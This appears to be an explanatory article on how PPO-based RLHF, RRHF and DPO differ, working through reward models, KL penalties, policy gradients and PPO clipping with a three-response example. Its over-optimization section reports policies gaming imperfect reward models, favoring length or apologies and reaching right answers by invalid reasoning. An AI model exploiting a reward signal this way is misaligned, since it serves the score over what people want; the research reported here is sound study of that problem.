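# How DPO, PPO-based RLHF and RRHF differ in reward models, sampling and hyperparameter sensitivity

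## Preference data, the training goal and the three methods in outline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback with proximal policy optimization (PPO-based RLHF), Rank Responses to align Human Feedback (RRHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are three methods for training a language model on judgments of which response to a prompt is better. Developers use them late in training an assistant, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to answer questions by imitating written examples. A person can judge answers without being able to write a good one, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that judgments are often easier to collect than written examples.

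### Language models as policies

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt x and the tokens already written. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response y:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The symbol π stands for "policy", a word from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that the text so far is a state, the next token is an action, and the model is a policy because it gives every action a probability. In preference training, the policy is the language model being trained.

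Multiplying several hundred small probabilities is awkward, so all three methods work with logarithms. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each token adds a number at or below zero, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality. RRHF corrects for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. DPO in its original form keeps the sum but compares it with the same response's sum under a second, frozen model.

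Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual step before preference training, raises the log-probability of example responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 this way on answers written by labelers, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes each training method by the weight with which it pushes a token's probability up or down. In SFT that weight is 1 for every token of every example, so SFT cannot mark a response as one to avoid.

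### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses and a label saying which response is better, a comparison that SFT lacks. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people for absolute scores instead, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained ones. Tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

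Labelers often compare more than two responses to each prompt, because reading the prompt is part of the work. Ziegler's team asked labelers to pick the best of four responses. Ouyang's labelers ranked between four and nine. A full ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking four responses gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36.

The labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which they considered quite high. Many labels no longer come from people. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods use a strong language model to pick the winner and the loser from other models' outputs.

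### Fixed and fresh responses

Writers often confuse when the responses that receive labels or scores are generated with who or what generates them. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses collected beforehand, while online training generates and judges new responses as it proceeds. Sampling is on-policy when the current version of the policy writes the training responses, and off-policy when anything else does, whether a person, another model, or an earlier version of the same policy.

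*BPO* (2024), a paper on online preference training, treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning. A run that keeps adding samples from intermediate versions of the policy is online, but it is on-policy only if it consistently trains on samples from the current version. In iterative DPO, for example, each round starts with pairs newly sampled from the latest policy, but these become a little stale as the policy changes during the round.

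Researchers use "on-policy", "online" and "offline" inconsistently enough to cause confusion. Lambert observes that the preference-training literature stretches "on-policy" to cover responses from the starting model, before any preference training. On the strict definition, those responses stop being on-policy as soon as training changes the policy. Ziegler and colleagues used "online" and "offline" to describe whether people kept supplying new labels during training, and the policy kept generating new responses even in their offline runs. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) classes RLHF as online and DPO as offline, but acknowledges that some researchers call RLHF offline when its reward model stays fixed.

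### The goal that PPO-based RLHF and DPO share

PPO-based RLHF looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that the policy π writes to it, and r(x, y) is the reward, a score for how good the response is. E means the average over prompts and the policy's responses. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model.

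KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single prompt, it is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. The measure is asymmetric, because it rises sharply when the policy often produces responses that the reference model rates as nearly impossible, but only to a limited extent when the policy stops producing a response that the reference model rates as likely. The number β, or beta, sets how strongly divergence is penalized. A large beta keeps the policy near its starting point, while a small one leaves it freer to increase reward.

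In PPO-based RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score accurately. The reward model is a network trained on preference pairs to score any response, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that it is accurate only on text like its training data. They add that the penalty preserves variety in the responses and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Ziegler and colleagues, who trained models to continue stories in a given style, also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labelers judged only the style.

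DPO has the same training goal. Rafailov's team derives DPO from this expression, so DPO and PPO-based RLHF differ in how they optimize for the goal and in what data they need.

In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replace the KL-penalised objective with a simpler goal: the policy should give higher probability to better responses and imitate the best one. They argue that RRHF needs no KL term because it collects its responses before training, whereas PPO samples from a model that keeps changing. The user therefore does not have to choose beta. No term in the RRHF loss penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point; the imitation term ties it to the best collected responses instead.

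### A three-response example

A small case makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with these properties:

| Response | Probability under the reference model | Log-probability | True reward | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.61 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0.3 | −1.20 | −1 | 4 |

Logarithms are natural, and beta is 0.5. The reference model gives the best response the lowest probability, which is the kind of fault preference training is meant to correct. The model's expected reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.1.

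Consider two alternatives. One policy always answers A. Its expected reward is 1, and its divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.2) = 1.61. A milder policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an expected reward of 0.5 and a divergence of 0.40. The last three columns give the value of the goal at three settings of beta:

| Policy | Expected reward | KL divergence | Beta = 0.1 | Beta = 0.5 | Beta = 2 |
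|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Milder policy | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.29 |
| Always A | 1 | 1.61 | 0.84 | 0.20 | −2.22 |

When beta is 0.5, the milder policy scores highest. At 0.1, the penalty is so small that always answering A scores highest, and at 2, the penalty outweighs the gain from either change. The choice of beta determines which policy is best even though the rewards here are the true ones, not a reward model's estimates.

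These averages are easy to work out by hand for three responses, but a real prompt has far too many possible responses to list, so every method needs a way to avoid listing them all.

### The three methods

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* as a general reinforcement-learning algorithm and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Two years later Ziegler's team, also at OpenAI, applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, using human comparisons. In March 2022 Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT, whose training recipe became standard: SFT, then a reward model trained on labelers' rankings, then PPO. In the PPO stage the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Labelers preferred the answers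 of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI later said that it had trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with slight differences in data collection. PPO training uses a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, which predicts the reward to expect from a partly written response.

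Yuan's team at Alibaba DAMO Academy and Tsinghua University introduced RRHF in April 2023. Before training, the user gathers several responses to each prompt from the starting model, other language models or people. A scorer then ranks them. The scorer can be a set of human labels, but Yuan and colleagues used a reward model in their main experiments. Training pushes the policy's length-adjusted log-probabilities for the responses into the scorer's order and adds an SFT-style term for the top response. It requires loading only one or two models. RRHF removes the value model and the sampling during training, but it usually still needs something to judge the responses.

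Rafailov's team, based mainly at Stanford University, followed with DPO in May 2023. DPO takes a fixed set of preference pairs and a reference model and trains the policy with a single classification loss. Instead of a separate reward model, it uses an implicit reward, which is beta times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. The policy generates no text during training, though some model or person must have written the pairs earlier. Lambert, who worked on several of the early DPO models, recalls that no clearly influential model used the method until Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 came out in late 2023. It has since become a common choice for open models, including Tülu 3 in 2024 and Olmo 3 in 2025, typically as one stage among several. Most new work on training after the SFT stage concerns reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable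 answers, such as mathematics.

### Three questions for a comparison

A human label covers only the responses that the labeler saw. A reward model can score any text, but it can be badly wrong about text unlike anything in its training data. DPO's implicit reward is a function of the policy itself, so it changes with every update.

The source of the responses affects which ones can be compared. Suppose the collected responses to the example prompt include only B and C. The labels can show that B beats C, but nobody has judged A, the best of the three. A policy that writes its own responses during training would initially produce A about one time in five, and a sound reward model would then score it above the others. However, this approach requires the policy to keep generating text, which is slow, and it requires a way to judge that text.

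A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which governs the size of each update. Both 2023 papers promote their methods as easier to tune than PPO, but they qualify the claim. Yuan and colleagues promise to avoid "complex" tuning, and Rafailov and colleagues "significant" tuning. A method with few hyperparameters can still fail if one of them is set badly. According to Lambert, the breakthrough DPO models of late 2023 all depended on finding a better, lower learning rate.

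## Why PPO needs a trained reward model

PPO needs a score for every response the policy writes during training, but no labeler has seen these responses because the policy has just written them. For the PPO stage of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels. Each pass through those prompts produces about 31,000 new responses, and the policy keeps changing as it trains.

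People cannot score text as fast as PPO generates it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem with Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips, but a reinforcement-learning system may need thousands of hours of experience. They considered it "prohibitively expensive" to use human feedback directly as the reward, so they trained a network to predict the human judgments and used its predictions instead. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions.

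The existing labels alone are not enough, because a new response will almost never match a labelled one word for word. Even if it did, the label would show only that one response was preferred to another, whereas PPO needs a numerical score. A reward model has to generalize from labelled pairs to new text and turn comparisons into scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models get from comparisons to scores through the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

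P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [ exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) ] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Christiano's team compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

In the three-response example, A has a reward of 1, B has 0 and C has −1. The gap between A and B is 1, so the model predicts that people prefer A to B 73% of the time. The gap of 2 between A and C gives 88%, and two responses with equal rewards give 50%. (This 73% is not comparable with the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers. Two people who each choose A 73% of the time, independently, agree with each other only about 61% of the time.)

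The formula implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows, but people also make mistakes on easy comparisons. Christiano's team therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which would lower the 73% to 71%.

To train the reward model, developers look for scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For a pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, the loss is:

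loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The loss on a pair of responses is 0.69 when the reward model scores them equally, 0.31 when it scores the preferred response higher by 1, and 1.31 when it scores the rejected response higher by 1. Each training step shifts the score gap in favor of the preferred response. The size of the loss gradient with respect to that gap equals the probability the model gave to the rejected response being the better one.

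Disagreement among labelers determines the size of the gap between the rewards for two responses, A and B. Suppose 100 people compare them and 73 choose A. Those 73 labels push the gap wider and the other 27 push it narrower, and they balance when the gap is about 1. If all 100 people chose A, nothing in the loss would stop the gap from growing.

When Ouyang's team split each ranking into pairs and shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same responses kept reappearing. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. This also takes less compute, since the model processes each of nine ranked responses once instead of running separately for each of the 36 pairs.

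### The network and its zero point

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer is replaced with a linear layer that outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built one this way in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where they trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They started from the SFT model and initialized the new layer randomly. Their reward model scores only complete summaries, so the policy gets no reward partway through.

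The reward model does not have to be as large as the policy. Stiennon's team made the two the same size, but Ouyang's team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for a 175-billion-parameter policy. The smaller model saved computation, and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

The loss does not determine the zero point of the scores. If the rewards for A, B and C were 101, 100 and 99, the gaps would be the same, and so would every predicted preference. The zero point can even differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt.

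Adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy either. At a beta of 0.5, the reference model, the milder policy and the policy that always answers A scored −0.10, 0.30 and 0.20 on the training goal. Adding 100 to every reward raises each score by 100, so the milder policy still scores highest. Rafailov and colleagues prove both results in general, and DPO depends on them.

Developers still choose a zero point for the reward, because large arbitrary offsets make reinforcement learning harder. Stiennon's team shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang's team did the same with labelers' example answers. Christiano's team also fixed the standard deviation of the rewards. Rescaling is a bigger change than shifting, because doubling every reward while keeping beta fixed has the same effect on the best policy as halving beta.

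### What the extra model costs

DPO and PPO's reward model both need labelled pairs, but the reward model also requires another training stage, another network in memory and a scoring pass for every response that the policy generates.

In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO on eight GPUs with 40 GB of memory each. They had to store both the policy and the reward model at reduced precision to make them fit. DPO drops the reward model but still uses a policy and a reference model, so it avoids only part of PPO's memory use.

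### Accuracy on new comparisons

Developers measure a reward model's accuracy on labeled pairs held back from training. Stiennon's team found that doubling the number of training comparisons raised this accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. On news summaries, which their reward model had not trained on, it agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time, so the model was close to the practical limit.

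A reward model with good average accuracy can still have a consistent bias. The one Stiennon's team trained had learned to favor longer summaries. The team asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Newer reward models are better, but their performance varies by task. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 of them, mostly on picking the one correct response out of four, where guessing would score 25%. The best model averaged 84.1 across six domains but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions, such as answering without using the letter "u".

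### Reward over-optimization

A reward model's error rate on held-out pairs understates the problem, because PPO does not sample the errors at random. It makes any high-scoring response more likely, whether or not the response deserves its score, so the policy drifts towards text that the reward model overrates. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, a reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies.

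To measure the effect, Stiennon's team trained policies using PPO with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, people liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. At the weakest penalties, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

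Human judgments cost too much for a detailed study, so Gao's team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on them, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then ran PPO against each proxy and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed this curve:

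R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak in the gold score at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gain falls to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. As reward models grew, a stayed nearly constant while b shrank, so a larger reward model allowed more optimization before the gold score began to fall.

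More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimize sooner. These results cover the gap between the proxy and the gold model, and any gap between the gold model and what people want would be additional.

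In Gao et al.'s experiments, the KL penalty acted only like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that point. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

A weak KL penalty can leave the policy much worse than it was before PPO. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran PPO on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with a reward model that was about 70% accurate and a KL coefficient of only 0.005. After one pass through the data, the policy beat its SFT starting point in just 0.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers. In another test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward-model score but improved the win rate. That fits Gao's account, since stopping early also helps a run that would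 otherwise go too far.

Fu's team also found a remedy that changes the reward. They took the score of the policy's response, subtracted the score of a response from the SFT model, and passed the difference through the logistic function, which capped the reward at 1. The resulting policy had a length-adjusted win rate of about 71% against the SFT model. The risk of collapse also varies by model. On a second dataset, ordinary PPO collapsed with Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B but improved steadily with Qwen3-4B.

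Over-optimization can occur without a reward model trained on preference pairs. The reward in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) came from rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score rose to 72%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds similar degradation in DPO when the policy moves far from its reference model.

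However, a flawed reward model does not always produce a rise and a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that is wrong by the same constant for every response. It still ranks responses perfectly, so optimizing against it does no harm. Damage comes from errors that favor some responses over others.

The most recent update to Gao's measurements asks how much optimization a given number of labels can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

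√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further movement brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimization. Labels have steeply diminishing returns: by the bare formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

Their experiments covered the same range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the predicted curve fitted the results closely. With noisy labels, a plain logarithm sometimes fitted just as well. The experiments picked or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy with PPO, so only the theory supports applying the formula to PPO.

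### Reward-model quality and the trained policy

A better reward model ought to give a better policy, but the evidence is mixed. Khaki's team ran PPO twice on the same prompts with two reward models of identical design. One had trained on a broad mix of preference datasets, the other on a single dataset called WebGPT. The results were:

| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
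| SFT model, before PPO | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| PPO, narrower reward model | 4.95 | 65.2% |
| PPO, broader reward model | 5.11 | 69.8% |

GPT-4 judges the answers on both benchmarks. Khaki and colleagues conclude that PPO is sensitive to the quality of the reward model. This is plausible, but each win rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so a gap of 4.7 points could be due to chance.

The RS-DPO paper also claims that its method is less sensitive to the reward model than PPO. RS-DPO samples 16 responses per prompt from the SFT model, scores them with a reward model and runs DPO on pairs whose scores differ by more than a threshold. At one threshold, switching to the broader reward model lowered RS-DPO's AlpacaEval win rate from 72.9% to 67.6%. This change is larger than PPO's and in the wrong direction, so the results do not establish that RS-DPO is more robust.

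Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that much better reward models made little difference to the policy's overall performance. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised its score on the original RewardBench test from 61.0 to 73.6, but raised the policy's average over 11 benchmarks only from 62.2 to 62.8. A 13-billion-parameter reward model with more varied training data scored highest on RewardBench, at 79.8, yet the policy trained with it averaged slightly lower, at 61.6.

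According to Malik et al., PPO can do much worse when the reward model comes from a different model family than the policy, even if that reward model ranks high on the benchmark. This is one reason a developer cannot simply download the top-ranked reward model and expect the best result.

Ivison's experiments showed the clearest gain in mathematics. With the larger reward model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 53% to 58%. These problems have exact answers, so a program could have scored the model's answers without a reward model.

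### When a program can supply the score

PPO needs a score for every response, but the score does not have to come from a learned network. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the reward can be 1 if the final answer matches and 0 if it does not. For a coding task, it can depend on whether the program passes a set of tests. Training then requires no preference pairs or reward model, although PPO still samples from the policy and uses its value model. Christiano's team notes that reinforcement learning also had its first large successes in domains where the reward was already well specified.

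Checkable rewards are also imperfect. Fu and colleagues note that a reward based only on the final answer can reinforce invalid reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. Similarly, tests can miss faults in a program.

Many requests to an assistant have no checkable answer. Open-ended writing made up 45.6% of the customer prompts that Ouyang's team sorted by type, and brainstorming another 11.2%. A program can count the words in a story, but judging whether the story is good takes a person or a model that predicts what people would prefer.

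## Why PPO samples from the model being trained

PPO scores responses that the policy has just generated, whether the score comes from a reward model or a program, because the training goal is to maximize expected reward. Expected reward is the average reward over the policy's own responses, weighted by the probability the policy gives each one, so it changes when the policy changes.

In the three-response example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for an average reward of −0.1. At a beta of 0.5, the best possible policy gives them probabilities of 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02, which raises the average to about 0.71 even though the reward for each response is unchanged. Of 100 responses saved from the reference model, about 20 would be A and 30 would be C, whereas the trained policy would write A about 73 times and C about twice. The saved responses would still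 average −0.1, well below the trained policy's average.

### Estimating the gradient from samples

To raise the average reward, PPO needs the gradient of that average, the direction in which to change the policy's weights. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, too many to calculate the gradient exactly, so PPO estimates it from a sample of responses.

Neural networks normally learn by tracing an error back through every step of the calculation that produced it. Rafailov and colleagues point out that this fails for generated text because text is discrete. A tiny change in the weights slightly changes a token's probability, but the sampled token either stays the same or switches to a different one. The average reward does vary smoothly with the probabilities, however, and its gradient can be rewritten using the fact that ∇π = π ∇log π:

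∇E[ r(y) ] = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and the sums run over all possible responses to one prompt. The last expression is again an average over the policy's own responses. The simpler methods that PPO builds on estimate it by sampling some responses, multiplying the gradient of each one's log-probability by its reward, and taking the mean. This estimate is the policy gradient. Unlike SFT's fixed weight of 1, a reward can be negative, and the update then makes the response less likely.

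The last step is valid only if the responses come from π itself. To see what goes wrong with old responses, give each of the three responses one adjustable number, where a higher number means a higher probability. The table shows how each number should change to raise the average reward of the trained policy, leaving out the KL penalty:

| Response | Gradient from the policy's own responses | Gradient from the reference model's responses |
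|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| B | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| C | −0.03 | −0.30 |

Both columns are averages over unlimited samples, so collecting more old responses would not fix the errors. The old responses push B up when it should go down, because B's reward of 0 is above the reference model's average of −0.1 but far below the average of 0.71 for a policy that mostly answers A. They also push hardest against C, which the policy already writes only 2% of the time.

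### Advantages

Raw rewards make the estimate noisy. If the rewards were 101, 100 and 99, training would strongly push up the probability of every sampled response, including C, and the small differences that matter would show only over a great many samples.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this noise. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the response. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged because the response probabilities must sum to 1, so pushing every response up equally has no net effect. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple choice of baseline, the moving average of all rewards so far in training.

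In PPO, the advantage of a response is its reward minus the policy's expected reward on that prompt. Under the reference model, A, B and C have advantages of 1.1, 0.1 and −0.9, and these would be the same if the rewards were 101, 100 and 99. Under the trained policy, the advantages are 0.29, −0.71 and −1.71. So as the policy changes, old advantages go out of date along with old responses, even if the reward model stays fixed.

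### One iteration of PPO

PPO alternates between generating responses and training on them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used batches of 512 prompts and generated about 256,000 responses in total, which works out at about 500 rounds and eight responses to each distinct prompt. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. The policy writes a response to each prompt, and the program stores the probability of every token.
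3. The reward model scores each complete response.
4. The reference model computes its own probability for every token, and the program subtracts the KL penalty from the reward.
5. The value model predicts the reward to expect at each point in the response, and the program uses these predictions to calculate advantages.
6. The optimizer takes several small steps on the policy, with a limit on how much each response can contribute. It also trains the value model.
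7. The program discards the responses, and the updated policy writes new ones for the next batch.

In the fourth step, the reward becomes:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The penalty is zero at the start of training. By the time the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02, the penalty has lowered A's reward from 1 to 0.35. B and C are now less likely than under the reference model, so the same formula raises their rewards from 0 and −1 to 0.35. Because all three rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing.

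In practice, PPO treats each token as a separate action. Ivison and colleagues apply the reward model's score only to the last token, but each token has its own KL penalty. To evaluate the earlier tokens, PPO uses the value model's predictions of the total remaining reward. The value model usually has the same design as the reward model and starts from its weights. Training reduces the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that follow.

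Response A has four tokens, so we can use it to show how the value model spreads credit across them. Suppose the value model predicts −0.1 before the first token, then 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 before the next three. The response receives its actual reward of 1 at the fourth token, and the KL penalty is still zero.

| Token | Prediction before | Reward received | Prediction after | Change | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
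|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | none | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The change for each token is the reward received plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. A token's advantage is its own change, plus λ times the next token's change, plus λ² times the one after that, and so on, where λ (lambda) is a hyperparameter between 0 and 1. At 1, each advantage depends on the reward the response earned, which makes it accurate on average but noisy. At 0, it depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions, which are steadier but may be wrong.

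When λ is 1, the first token's advantage is 1.1, the same as when the whole response counts as one action. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that it is more natural to describe the response as one action, because the reward model scores only complete responses.

### The probability ratio and clipping

Generating responses is slow, so PPO takes several training steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio, which is the probability under the current policy divided by the probability under the policy that wrote the batch:

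ρ = π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

If the probability of A rises from 0.2 to 0.25, its ratio ρ is 1.25. The current policy would write A 25% more often than the policy that generated the stored batch, so each sample of A counts 1.25 times as much. PPO increases the average of ρ times the advantage. When every ratio is 1, the gradient of this average is the ordinary policy gradient.

In principle, ratios could correct for any amount of change, but the estimate gets noisier as the policies become more different. Correcting the reference model's responses for use with the trained policy would take ratios of 3.66 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.07 for C. By a standard formula for effective sample size, 100 such responses would be equivalent to about 36 sampled from the trained policy. Longer responses make the estimate noisier, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens.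 If each of 200 tokens became 2% more likely, the ratio for the response would be about 52.

PPO avoids these huge products by using a separate ratio for each token, and it also limits each ratio's effect. Without a limit, according to Schulman and colleagues, repeated steps on the same samples often cause "destructively large policy updates". Their solution is to clip the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2, and to use the smaller of two values:

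min( ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

Treating each response as one action again, four cases show how this works:

| Response and advantage | Change in probability | Ratio | Unclipped value | Clipped value | Value used | Further push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1.1 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.32 | None |
| A, 1.1 | 0.20 to 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.83 | Up |
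| C, −0.9 | 0.30 to 0.21 | 0.70 | −0.63 | −0.72 | −0.72 | None |
| C, −0.9 | 0.30 to 0.39 | 1.30 | −1.17 | −1.08 | −1.17 | Down |

In the first row, A has become more than 20% more likely, so the clip cuts its ratio from 1.25 to 1.2. The value stays at 1.32 even if A becomes more likely still, so this sample no longer contributes to the gradient. In the second row, A has become less likely despite its positive advantage. The minimum selects the unclipped value, so the gradient from this sample still raises A's probability. The same applies to C with the directions reversed.

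On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman's team found that PPO scored an average of 0.82 with a clip range of 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, where a random policy scores 0. The unclipped version's average was so low partly because it did very badly on one task.

Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio past the limit, but the ratio can still go past it. All responses depend on the same weights, so training on one can push the ratios in another past the limit. The limit also applies to each token separately, so four tokens that each become 20% more likely make the whole response about twice as likely.

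The clip restrains change from the policy that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty always measures change from the reference model. Each new batch resets the ratios to 1, so changes can accumulate across batches despite the clip. If A's probability grew by exactly 20% per batch, it would rise from 0.20 to 0.24 after one batch and pass 0.73 on the eighth.

### How fresh the responses must be

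PPO generally learns only from samples of the model it is training, which Yuan and colleagues contrast with RRHF. These samples can be slightly old, however. Ouyang's team split each batch of 512 responses into eight groups of 64 and took one training step on each. Only the first step was strictly on-policy, and by the eighth, the policy had changed seven times since it generated the responses.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap policy lag and defines an update as on-policy when the ratio is 1. Even with no lag, the ratio can differ slightly from 1, because developers often generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can compute different probabilities from identical weights.

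In experiments by Ahmadian's team, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average. They take this as a sign that the policy changed slowly and training stayed close to on-policy.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OPPO*, report that a lag of five steps slowed learning and reduced the model's final quality. Their system, OPPO, has a much smaller lag. It starts a few more responses than each batch needs, trains on those that finish first, and carries the unfinished ones over to the next step. About 78% of responses were not delayed, and another 20% waited one step. OPPO also scores responses while they are still being generated. Together, the two changes made training 1.8 to 2.8 times faster, with about the same final reward as ordinary PPO.

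### Four models in memory

Of the four models in a full PPO setup, the policy and the value model use the most memory for their size because training them requires storing gradients and running averages for each of their weights. The reference model and the reward model only process text.

InstructGPT's value model and reward model each had 6 billion parameters. With the 175-billion-parameter policy and a reference model of the same size, the four models total 362 billion parameters, or 724 GB at two bytes each, excluding what the optimizer stores.

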